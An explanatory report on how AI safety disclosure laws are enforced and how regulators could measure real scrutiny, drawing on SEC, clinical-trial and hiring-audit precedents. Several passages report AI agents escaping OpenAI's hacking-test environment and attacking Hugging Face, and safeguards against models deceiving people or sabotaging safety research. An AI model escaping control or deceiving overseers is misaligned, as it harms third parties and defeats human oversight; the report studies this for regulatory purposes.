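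The FDA, which can impose the fines, sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than thirteen years after the law passed. There is no public record of it ever collecting a fine. It had also sent a few dozen preliminary warning letters, and by its own account most recipients then filed. Letters cost almost nothing, so the FDA could presumably have sent thousands. Sponsors seem to have responded to being noticed, while the unused threat of $10,000 a day had little effect.

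Outsiders can at least tell which clinical trials have overdue results, because sponsors register most trials before they start and give an expected completion date. DeVito and Goldacre's group at Oxford runs a website that works out when results are due and names the late sponsors.

### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 has no such list. The law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers who use certain automated tools to screen job candidates to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. Penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

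In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The investigators found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The 18 out of 391 employers could represent a compliance rate anywhere from about 5%, if all 391 used tools covered by the law, to 100%, if only the 18 did. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and the city's rules interpret this narrowly. The tool's output must be the only factor, count for more than any other factor, or override conclusions that people reached from other evidence. An employer whose recruiters look at a score alongside a CV can decide that the law doesn't apply, and doesn't have to tell anyone, so neither the students nor the city could tell which figure was closer to the true rate. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance",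 because the absence of an audit proves neither compliance nor a violation.

Publishing an audit could also hurt an employer. An audit showing that a hiring tool favours men gives a rejected woman evidence for a discrimination suit, so the employer's lawyer would naturally look for a reason why the disclosure law didn't apply.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them, so few complaints were to be expected. When the auditors made test calls to the city's complaint line, staff failed to route three-quarters of them correctly. The city's consumer department had found one case of noncompliance among 32 companies, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

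AI law has a similar problem with scope. Under SB 53, a developer counts its own training compute and decides whether a modification is "substantial". If it publishes nothing about a new version, an outsider can't tell whether the version fell just below the threshold or the developer ignored the law. The simplest remedy is a short signed statement from anyone who trains a model with at least, say, a tenth of the threshold. Heron's developer might write, "We estimate 9.0 × 10^25 operations, including reinforcement learning, so no report is due." An official could question that number, and the developer could face a penalty for knowingly misstating it.

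### Late reports under voluntary promises

Before any of the AI laws took effect, leading developers had promised to publish safety information, in commitments to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Several then released important models without it. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published a short model report about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a report, saying the model wasn't at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report about six weeks later.

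Google and OpenAI were both arguing about scope, much like a New York employer. SB 53 settles part of that argument, because it counts a public release as deployment whatever the developer calls it. Its compute threshold is also a firmer criterion than a company's opinion about which models are at the frontier.

Sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter in August 2025 accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments over Gemini. By then, Google had published its report and millions of people were using the model. Bad publicity can make a company publish a report late rather than not at all, but a late report doesn't help a reviewer who needed it before release.

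### The first complaint under SB 53

SB 53 turned these promises into law on 1 January 2026. Within six weeks, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first prominent accusation, over OpenAI's release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February. The model had a safety report, but the group said OpenAI had broken its own safety framework in releasing it.

The model was the first that OpenAI had classified as "high" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models at that level, to prevent behaviour such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before the release.

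OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

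OpenAI's reading may be sincere, but the company published its clarification in the report that accompanied the model, so nobody outside the company could object before the release. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and justifies the change within 30 days. OpenAI could easily have done this before the release, and the complaint would have been much weaker.

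Nolan reports that the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No court has ruled on either interpretation. Agencies often have good reasons to keep an investigation quiet, but other developers learned nothing about how strictly the state would interpret their frameworks.

The dispute also gives companies a reason to keep specific commitments out of their compliance frameworks. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI only because the framework contained a fairly specific commitment. Anthropic publishes a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and keeps its better-known safety policy voluntary, so breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy probably wouldn't violate the part of SB 53 that requires developers to follow their frameworks.

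### California sues OpenAI under older laws

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month, when his office said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)).

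Bonta sued on 16 November. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public-nuisance statute, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

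Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed 27. The gap may be legal, because SB 53 requires reports only of incidents that meet its narrow definition, and many escapes may have harmed nobody. But anyone who relied on the company's publications would have badly underestimated how often its controls failed, and only an investigator with legal powers obtained the larger number.

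Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering even the subpoena with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and of withholding details of the full set of incidents. OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working with Bonta's office, and that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major developer has found (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). A court has yet to decide the allegations.

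The choice of laws is understandable, because the Unfair Competition Law covers misleading statements to customers generally, so the state doesn't need to show that a statement concerned catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. Bonta is also asking for court orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models and make it give up profits. But the case began with an attack, and the lawsuit followed four months later. Once the harm was public, investigators were asking what OpenAI had known, which is a much easier question to think of than whether a report that looks normal is false.

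In February, California Attorney General Rob Bonta described a programme to expand his office's own AI expertise, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*.

### The EU's powers since August 2026

The European Commission has wider powers. It can demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model, and it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine a provider for breaking the AI Act, refusing access, or answering a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Because it can fine providers for incomplete information, the Commission can punish an empty answer without proving that anyone lied.

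If the AI Office doubts Heron's 97%, it can first hold a structured dialogue with the developer, then send a formal request that states its legal basis and purpose, specifies the information it wants and sets a deadline. A request for "all results from the business interface, including runs with the filter off" would be hard to answer vaguely. If the developer claims no such runs exist and an employee later produces the results, the developer has a serious problem.

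The Commission doesn't have to announce these requests, so outsiders can't tell from its silence whether it has sent none or has sent several and received good answers. It could publish a yearly count of requests, and the share that led to a correction, without revealing trade secrets. Models on the European market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply, so a missing report for an older model may be legal.

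### What a penalty is worth

A penalty deters a company that cares only about money if the chance of paying it, multiplied by its size, exceeds what the company gains from the violation:

probability of penalty × size of penalty > gain from violating

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek them (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). If a developer thinks it has a 10% chance of paying the maximum, its expected cost is $100,000. That is about 1% of one week's revenue for a firm with $500 million in annual revenue, the level at which the law's main duties begin, and about 0.01% for a firm with $50 billion.

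Now suppose Heron earns $2 million in profit a week, and disclosing the unfiltered interface would delay its release by three weeks. If those sales are lost rather than postponed, disclosure costs Heron $6 million. A $1 million fine wouldn't change its decision even if it were sure to be fined. With a 10% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $60 million to deter Heron.

The maximum fine in the EU is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the firm with $50 billion in revenue, that is $1.5 billion, so a 10% chance of paying it has an expected cost of $150 million, about 16% of a week's revenue. For the smaller firm, the maximum would be €15 million. If a euro is worth about a dollar, the expected cost is $1.5 million, which is also about 16% of a week's revenue but still less than the $6 million that Heron's developer would save.

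Actual fines under both regimes would probably be lower than these figures, because regulators seldom impose the maximum on a first offender. They could also be higher, because one bad report might contain several violations, and New York allows up to $3 million for a repeat offence. The number of violations can matter more than the maximum fine for each one. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. Eighty violations would cost them $400,000 in total, but courts applying California's consumer laws sometimes count each person a company misled. A million misled customers would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion for each entity.

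The probability of detection is the part of this calculation that regulators can change fastest. Raising it from 10% to 50% has the same effect as multiplying the fine by five and also gives the agency information about the model. Shen and colleagues recommend that a disclosure law name one primary enforcer, give it enough resources and set penalties in proportion to the violation. They point out that AB 2013, California's training data law, names no enforcer.

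### Reputation and private harm

Developers also care about customers, recruits and investors, and some of them care about safety. A bank choosing an AI supplier may rule out one that California has accused of deception. Losing that contract could easily cost the developer more than $100,000, but nobody has measured this effect for AI reports, and companies that missed voluntary deadlines in 2025 seem to have suffered little for it.

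Lawsuits are a more concrete threat. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, alleging among other things that they suppressed internal safety warnings about ChatGPT (Florida Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). PPC Land (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. The Associated Press counted at least eight states that had sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users before California did. If a company has made a written safety claim, lawyers in such cases can compare it with the company's internal messages.

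But the threat of lawsuits can also discourage disclosure. Shen and colleagues observe that a developer that fully discloses its training data may face copyright or privacy claims far larger than any penalty for withholding it, so breaking the disclosure law can be the rational choice. The same could happen with safety reports. If Heron's developer discloses a known weakness and someone later exploits it, the victim's lawyer will quote the report. A legislature could reduce this problem by limiting the use of prompt, accurate disclosures as evidence of fault, although victims would then lose some of their evidence.

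### Employees who know that a report is false

Evidence from corporate fraud supports relying partly on employees, such as an engineer who knows that Heron's 97% came from a filtered test. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. The study includes only detected cases, so it can't show how many frauds stayed hidden. Accounting fraud also differs from a misleading safety test, but both tend to leave evidence inside the company.

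SB 53 protects safety staff from retaliation, requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, and entitles successful whistleblowers to their legal fees, according to the National Law Review. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual report on what whistleblowers disclose. A product manager who learns that the business interface has no filter may not be covered by SB 53's protections and may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

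SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward, whereas the SEC pays them between 10% and 30% of what it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed a much larger share of frauds in health care, where they can claim part of the money the government recovers, than in other industries. The comparison wasn't an experiment, so rewards may not explain the whole difference.

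Paying whistleblowers the same share of fines as the SEC does wouldn't be enough in California. Even at the SEC's top rate of 30%, the maximum reward under SB 53 would be $300,000, and an engineer at a frontier developer could lose more than that in company shares if reporting ended her career there. A fixed reward or a guarantee to replace lost earnings would suit a law with small fines better. Any reward will also attract weak claims, so the attorney general would need staff who can recognise the serious ones.

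### Free-speech limits on compelled disclosure

American companies can challenge a disclosure duty as compelled speech under the First Amendment. Courts let governments require companies to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product, provided the duty is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. The Supreme Court set out this lenient test in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. Courts apply a far stricter test to a law that makes a company express an opinion on a disputed subject.

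The decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) depended on this difference. California had required large social media companies to report to the attorney general whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and how they moderated such content. A federal appeals court found that these parts of the law probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies state their views on contested political questions. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce those parts.

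Another ruling from the same court, *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), may matter more for AI. California had required online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content and to give officials the assessments on request. The court held that this, too, was probably unconstitutional, even though the assessments would stay confidential. Sending a model report privately to an agency would therefore not remove the constitutional problem.

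AI developers and states can both make strong arguments about these cases. A state can argue that the chance of a model helping someone make a pathogen is a question about a product's physical danger, unlike the meaning of "hate speech". SB 53 also lets developers write their own frameworks and mostly asks them to summarise assessments they have already made. But a statement that Heron's remaining risk is "acceptable" is an opinion, unlike the factual statement that "Heron refused 58% of these requests with the filter off". A cautious legislature would put the numbers, test conditions and thresholds in one part of the form and the developer's overall judgement in another. A court could then strike down the requirement to give a judgement and keep the factual part, which is the part a reviewer can check.

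xAI is testing the limits in a case about training data. It sued on 29 December 2025 to block AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their datasets covering twelve kinds of information (Goodwin (2026)). xAI argues that the law forces it to speak, and that it takes trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment, according to Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. The company has since sued Colorado over its AI Act as well, as Simpson notes in *xAI v. Bonta*.

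The trade-secret argument would be weaker against SB 53, because developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish. But if a legislature allows more redaction so that its law survives a lawsuit, the public has less to examine.

### Penalties that reward vague answers

Punishing false statements can make reports less informative. Heron's developer risks a penalty if it writes "Heron refused 97% of dangerous requests on every interface", because the claim is specific and wrong. It could instead write "Heron performed strongly in extensive misuse testing", which nobody can prove false. A careful lawyer will prefer the vaguer sentence even when the engineers have good results to report. SB 53's good-faith exception reduces the risk of a penalty, but a company still avoids any dispute by saying less.

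An agency can remove most of the advantage of omitting details by treating each omission as a violation. If the form requires the number of attempts, the interface and the threshold, "extensive misuse testing" is an incomplete filing, and an official can reject it without knowing whether it is true. The official could give the developer five working days to complete it and charge a daily penalty after that. The law could waive the penalty for honest mistakes that the developer corrects soon after discovering them, which would give engineers a reason to keep checking their figures after release.

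Ambiguous commitments need a different rule. Courts often read an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it. If California read safety frameworks the same way, OpenAI would have had to follow the stricter reading of its cybersecurity commitment, or openly amend the commitment, before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Developers would respond by writing more clearly or by promising less, so a state that adopted the rule would also need to set some minimum commitments, which SB 53 largely leaves to the companies.

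## Measuring whether a requirement produces scrutiny

If California rejected every vague report and held developers to the strict reading of their own frameworks, nearly all of them might file complete reports on time within a year or two. An evaluator still couldn't tell from the filing rate whether anyone had scrutinised a model, because both of Heron's original reports met the statute. Similarly, Ontario's hospitals reported near-total use of the surgical checklist, but deaths barely changed.

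Page counts are also a poor measure of scrutiny, because developers add pages both when they fear a penalty for leaving something out and when they want to bury an awkward result. An evaluator needs to know what reviewers asked, what the developer answered, and what changed afterwards.

### Questions and revised drafts at the SEC

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publishes the questions, answers and revisions from its reviews of companies making an initial public offering (IPO), their first sale of shares to the public. The company files a registration statement about its business, finances and risks. SEC staff send a comment letter, the company answers each point and revises the statement, and the process repeats until the staff are satisfied. The letters and replies become public no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect. An outsider can then match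 each question with its answer and with any edit that followed.

*Post-mortem* (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026) reports that SpaceX filed a confidential draft with the SEC on 30 March 2026, received 56 comments on 24 April and went public on 12 June, after four rounds of letters. The SEC released the correspondence on 13 July. In May, Usvyatsky and McKenna had compared the draft with the public version and tried to infer from the edits what SEC staff had asked. They did well on several subjects, including monthly user numbers, risk factors and shareholders' rights, but could not infer the questions that SpaceX had answered without changing the filing.

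Outsiders can also use the letters to check whether the staff asked a particular question. Bloomberg Tax's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* mentions an investor group that was waiting to see whether the staff had asked about impairment testing, which checks whether an asset is still worth its recorded value.

Lowry, Michaely and Volkova (2020), in *Information Revealed through the Regulatory Process*, studied this correspondence statistically. An earlier version of their paper reports an average of 3.8 letters per company. They sorted the text into topics by finding words that tend to occur together, and measured how much one body of text differed from another. They found that companies added disclosure on the precise topics the staff had raised.

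The staff most often raised revenue recognition, the rules on when a company may count a sale as income. When they were more concerned about it, companies were more likely to withdraw their offerings. Existing owners also sold more of their own shares in the offering, and the shares later traded less easily and earned lower returns. Investors had not found these concerns on their own, which suggests that the staff were finding real weaknesses.

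The study can't show that the questions caused any of those outcomes, because companies with weak accounts probably attract more questions and perform worse. It also lacks a good comparison group, because the SEC reviews nearly every IPO. And a company can add three paragraphs on the right topic without making them accurate or useful.

Alexander Platt, a law professor, thinks the process isn't worthwhile. In *CLL-16* (2026), a letter to the SEC, he writes that staff review adds four or five months to an average IPO. He cites studies in which SEC comments did not reduce underpricing (selling the shares for less than investors turn out to be willing to pay) or later shareholder lawsuits. These findings are compatible with those of Lowry and her colleagues, because a review can improve a document without improving outcomes like these. An evaluator should measure document quality and outcomes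 separately.

The difference matters more for AI. A company can often satisfy the SEC by describing a risk more clearly, but substantive engagement with a model requires more than a clearer description. If Heron's developer answers a question by adding the sentence "The business interface has no filter", it has improved the report without changing the product.

### Comment letters to listed companies

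The SEC also reviews the annual reports of listed companies at least once every three years. Platt accepts that studies have found significant value in these reviews.

Ryans (2021), in *Textual Classification of SEC Comment Letters*, tested whether the wording of a letter could predict that the company would restate its accounts. He trained a statistical model on letters from 2006 and 2007, labelled by whether the company restated in the year after the letter became public. He then used the model to classify the 2008 letters, and repeated the process each year through 2016. Companies whose letters the model flagged were about 60% more likely to restate than the others. After he controlled for other known predictors, flagged companies were still more likely to restate, by about 30% of the average rate.

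Ryans also cites earlier research in which more than half of reviews in most years produced a letter, which suggests that many letters raise only minor points. An evaluator who counts letters will therefore mix trivial questions with serious ones. Minor letters may still do some good. After a company received one, its share price tended to respond more strongly to reported earnings, a sign that investors found the figures more credible.

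None of this shows that a letter caused a restatement, since bad accounts could have led to both. Even if it did, the restatement would be hard to count as a success or a failure, because it would probably mean both that the reviewer caught an error and that the company's ordinary controls had missed it.

### Six indicators and their failures

An AI agency could collect six indicators fairly cheaply, but each can mislead.

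| Indicator | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of submissions that drew a question | Somebody read them | Staff can ask trivial questions to raise the figure |
| Changes made after questions | The questions mattered | The developer may have changed only the wording, or planned the change already |
| Releases delayed or narrowed | Findings reached the release decision | Developers also delay for commercial reasons, and those that fix faults early need no delay |
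| Reviewer hours | The agency had time to check | A muddled report takes longer to read than a clear one |
| Text copied from earlier submissions | Nobody rethought the report for this model | Some text ought to stay the same |
| Faults found after release that the submission should have shown | The review missed something | Popular models attract more people looking for faults |

The number of questions depends partly on who the reviewers are and how busy they are. Gunny and Hermis (2020), in *How Busyness Influences SEC Compliance Activities*, found that the SEC issues fewer comment letters when its staff are busy. Platt cites research in which companies received fewer and milder comments if their auditor was the SEC reviewer's former employer. If questions to one developer fall by half, an evaluator should check the reviewers' workload and former employers before concluding that the developer's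 reports have improved.

It also matters whether a study counts comments or the requests within them. *FilingLoop* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) split 3,012 SEC comments, mostly on IPOs, into 6,099 requests and found that 63% of the comments contained more than one. About 77% of the requests called for a change to the filing, while the rest asked for explanations, supporting material or commitments. *FilingLoop* counted a change as made only if it appeared in the final filing, so a promise in the company's reply wasn't enough. An AI agency should apply the same rule and record separately whether the model itself changed.

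Withdrawn IPOs show why delays are ambiguous evidence of scrutiny. *Make IPOs Great Again* (Platt, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) estimates that about 40% of companies that file for an IPO never complete one. Some may have had problems that SEC staff exposed. Others were also looking for a buyer and used the SEC's review to reassure bidders. An agency that wants to count delays as evidence of scrutiny should record the reason for each one when it happens.

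The last indicator is closest to what an evaluator cares about, but someone has to decide what a submission "should have shown", and it would be safer to decide this in advance. For example, the agency could count any fault that testers can reproduce under conditions the developer claimed to have tested.

### Copied text

Companies reuse a lot of text in their annual reports. *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) examines American annual reports from 1996 to 2013. Their median length rose from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. Boilerplate and repetition from year to year increased, while the text became less specific and harder to read. New rules explained most of the extra length, and three of 150 topics (fair value, internal controls and risk factors) accounted for nearly all of it. This is a discouraging precedent for AI model reports, whose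 closest equivalent is probably the risk factors section.

An agency can measure copying by splitting each report into overlapping runs of, say, five words and calculating what share of them appeared in the developer's previous report. Changing one word removes up to five matching runs, so light editing can lower the share considerably. A developer could also ask a language model to rephrase the whole report, which would bring the share close to zero without any new thinking.

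An evaluator learns more from where text was copied than from how much was copied. It doesn't matter if Heron's developer reuses its description of how graders score transcripts. But if Heron has a new business interface and the section on test conditions is identical to last year's, a reviewer should ask whether anyone ran the tests again. New text deserves attention too. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) found that companies that substantially changed the language of their annual reports tended to have poor share returns afterwards, and that investors were slow to notice.

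Evaluators need to keep their own copies of earlier documents. Zhu found nine cases in which an AI developer changed the text of its safety framework but kept the same web address or version label.

A regulator's questions to one company can also reduce copying in other companies' disclosures. *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure* reports that after the SEC commented on an industry leader's risk disclosures, other companies in the industry made theirs more specific. An evaluator who looks only at the developers that received questions would miss this benefit.

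### Planting known faults

An agency can estimate the chance that a reviewer would catch a serious fault by giving reviewers trial submissions that contain known errors. This chance is the first probability in the formula from the Heron example, and none of the indicators above measures it.

A separate team would insert a fault into an old model report, with the developer's permission. For instance, it might add an unfiltered interface to the product description and leave the test section covering only the filtered one. The team would also send reviewers some reports without planted faults, because otherwise a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score. Reviewers would know that the agency runs such tests, but not which submissions are part of them. Once a reviewer objected, the team would record the objection and stop the exercise before anyone contacted the developer.

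Schroter and colleagues (2008) ran a similar test on reviewers for the *BMJ* in *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* They inserted nine major errors into each of three papers. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, or about 29%. Short training made little difference to how many errors reviewers found.

If AI reviewers caught 6 of 20 planted faults, their detection rate would be 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 54%. The agency would know that its reviewers miss many faults, but the share they miss could plausibly be anywhere from nearly half to nearly nine in ten.

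Comparing two procedures takes many more trials. Suppose reviewers catch 30% of faults from documents alone, and the agency hopes that adding a briefing will raise this to 50%. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of faults that each group must review is approximately:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.5, this gives about 90 faults per group. Detecting an improvement from 30% to 40% would take about 350 faults per group, and detecting one from 30% to 60% would take about 40.

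Putting several faults in each report saves work, but a reviewer's tiredness or skill will affect the results for all of them. If each report contains five faults and the results within a report have a correlation of 0.2, the agency needs 1.8 times as many faults as it would with one fault per report. Each group then needs 162 faults, in 33 reports instead of 90.

An agency can also build tests from its own past reviews. Zhang and colleagues tested AI systems this way on 380 SEC review tasks from 96 companies, with the staff's real comments hidden. The best system satisfied 28% of the staff's requests. That score depends on revision as well as fault-finding, because one AI agent had to raise the concern and another had to revise the filing. The approach also gives no credit for finding a fault that the SEC missed, though Zhang and colleagues did not treat the SEC's clearance of a filing as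 proof that it had no faults.

A planted-fault rate covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant and that are visible on paper. If Heron's weakness appears only when an expert attacks the model, the agency needs to plant it in a test model. Reviewers may also recognise fakes, since they know the handful of frontier developers well. And the test can't show whether a minister or commissioner would delay a valuable product after a reviewer found a fault.

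### Introducing a requirement in stages

To estimate a requirement's effect on developers, a government could introduce it gradually, as the Norwegian hospitals did with the surgical checklist. Suppose eight developers each release one model a quarter. Each quarter, the government randomly selects two more developers to follow the requirement, until all eight are covered in the fourth. In each of the first three quarters, an evaluator can compare the developers already covered with those not yet covered, to avoid mistaking a general improvement in the industry for an effect of the rule.

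Those three quarters would yield 12 releases under the requirement and 12 without it. If serious faults affect one release in ten, and the requirement halves that rate, the evaluator would expect 1.2 faulty releases without it and 0.6 with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. By the formula used for planted faults, detecting that difference reliably would take about 430 releases in each group, or about 27 years at 32 releases a year.

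Counting smaller units adds less evidence than it seems to. Zhu had 392 changes to safety frameworks, but they came from only eight revisions, and changes within a revision tend to resemble one another. He therefore treated each revision as one unit when he compared the three that companies had explained in prose with the five they had itemised. Eight revisions can be divided into groups of three and five in only 56 ways, so even the most lopsided result possible would have had a 1-in-56 chance of arising by luck.

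Developers would also react to the schedule. A developer due to start in July might bring a release forward to June. Others might improve their reports after hearing what questions the first two had to answer, much as companies did after the SEC commented on an industry leader. Those improvements would be good for safety, but they would make the requirement look less effective than it was.

Disasters are too rare to use as the outcome measure. If ten years and 320 releases passed without one, the 95% upper bound on the risk would still be about 1% per release, by the same arithmetic as for Heron's 300 clean attempts. At 32 releases a year, a risk that high would mean a disaster roughly every three years.

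A pilot should therefore measure something common, such as missing test conditions or claims that prove wrong on retesting. Thirty-two reports with 20 claims each would give an agency 640 claims a year. After its ordinary review, the agency could pick 100 accepted claims at random and have another team test them thoroughly. If eight were wrong, the error rate among accepted claims would be about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15%. The agency could repeat this every year to see whether the rate fell. It would learn how many errors its ordinary review was missing, which no regime can currently report, though not how much the threat of retesting had improved all 640 claims.

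### What AI regimes publish

None of the three regimes below has to publish enough for an outsider to calculate most of the indicators.

| Data | EU | California | US federal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models or reports exist | A list of models with systemic risk, which the Commission must publish | The reports themselves | No duty to publish |
| Questions and resulting changes | No duty to publish | No duty to publish | No duty to publish |
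| Releases delayed or narrowed | No regular figures | No regular figures | Occasional announcements |
| Reviewer hours | No duty to publish | No duty to publish | No duty to publish |
| Text to compare for copying | Summaries, only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Redacted frameworks and reports | None |
| Faults found after release | Incident reports go to the AI Office | Yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports from 2027 | No duty to publish |

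The EU may produce a broader assessment, since the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to evaluate by August 2028 how the AI Office is functioning and whether it has enough powers and resources. That evaluation would be far more useful if it included how many questions the office asked and how many models were changed, but the office would need to start recording both now.

For the federal review, De Mooy proposes annual unclassified statistics on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided. She also suggests a public log of extensions and a duty to notify Congress or an inspector general if the reports stop. Those figures would reveal delays and restrictions without exposing the tests. They wouldn't show whether reviewers could find a fault, so officials would also need to publish results from planted-fault tests, which they could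 do without describing the faults.

Starting on 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries of critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must produce annual summaries of whistleblower reports. Because the summaries will combine anonymised cases, outsiders won't be able to compare an incident with what the developer wrote before release. The Office of Emergency Services could make that comparison itself and publish only the number of incidents that involved a weakness the developer's transparency report had left out. That number would be evidence about SB 53 itself, which Singer and colleagues describe as a way to generate evidence for future laws.
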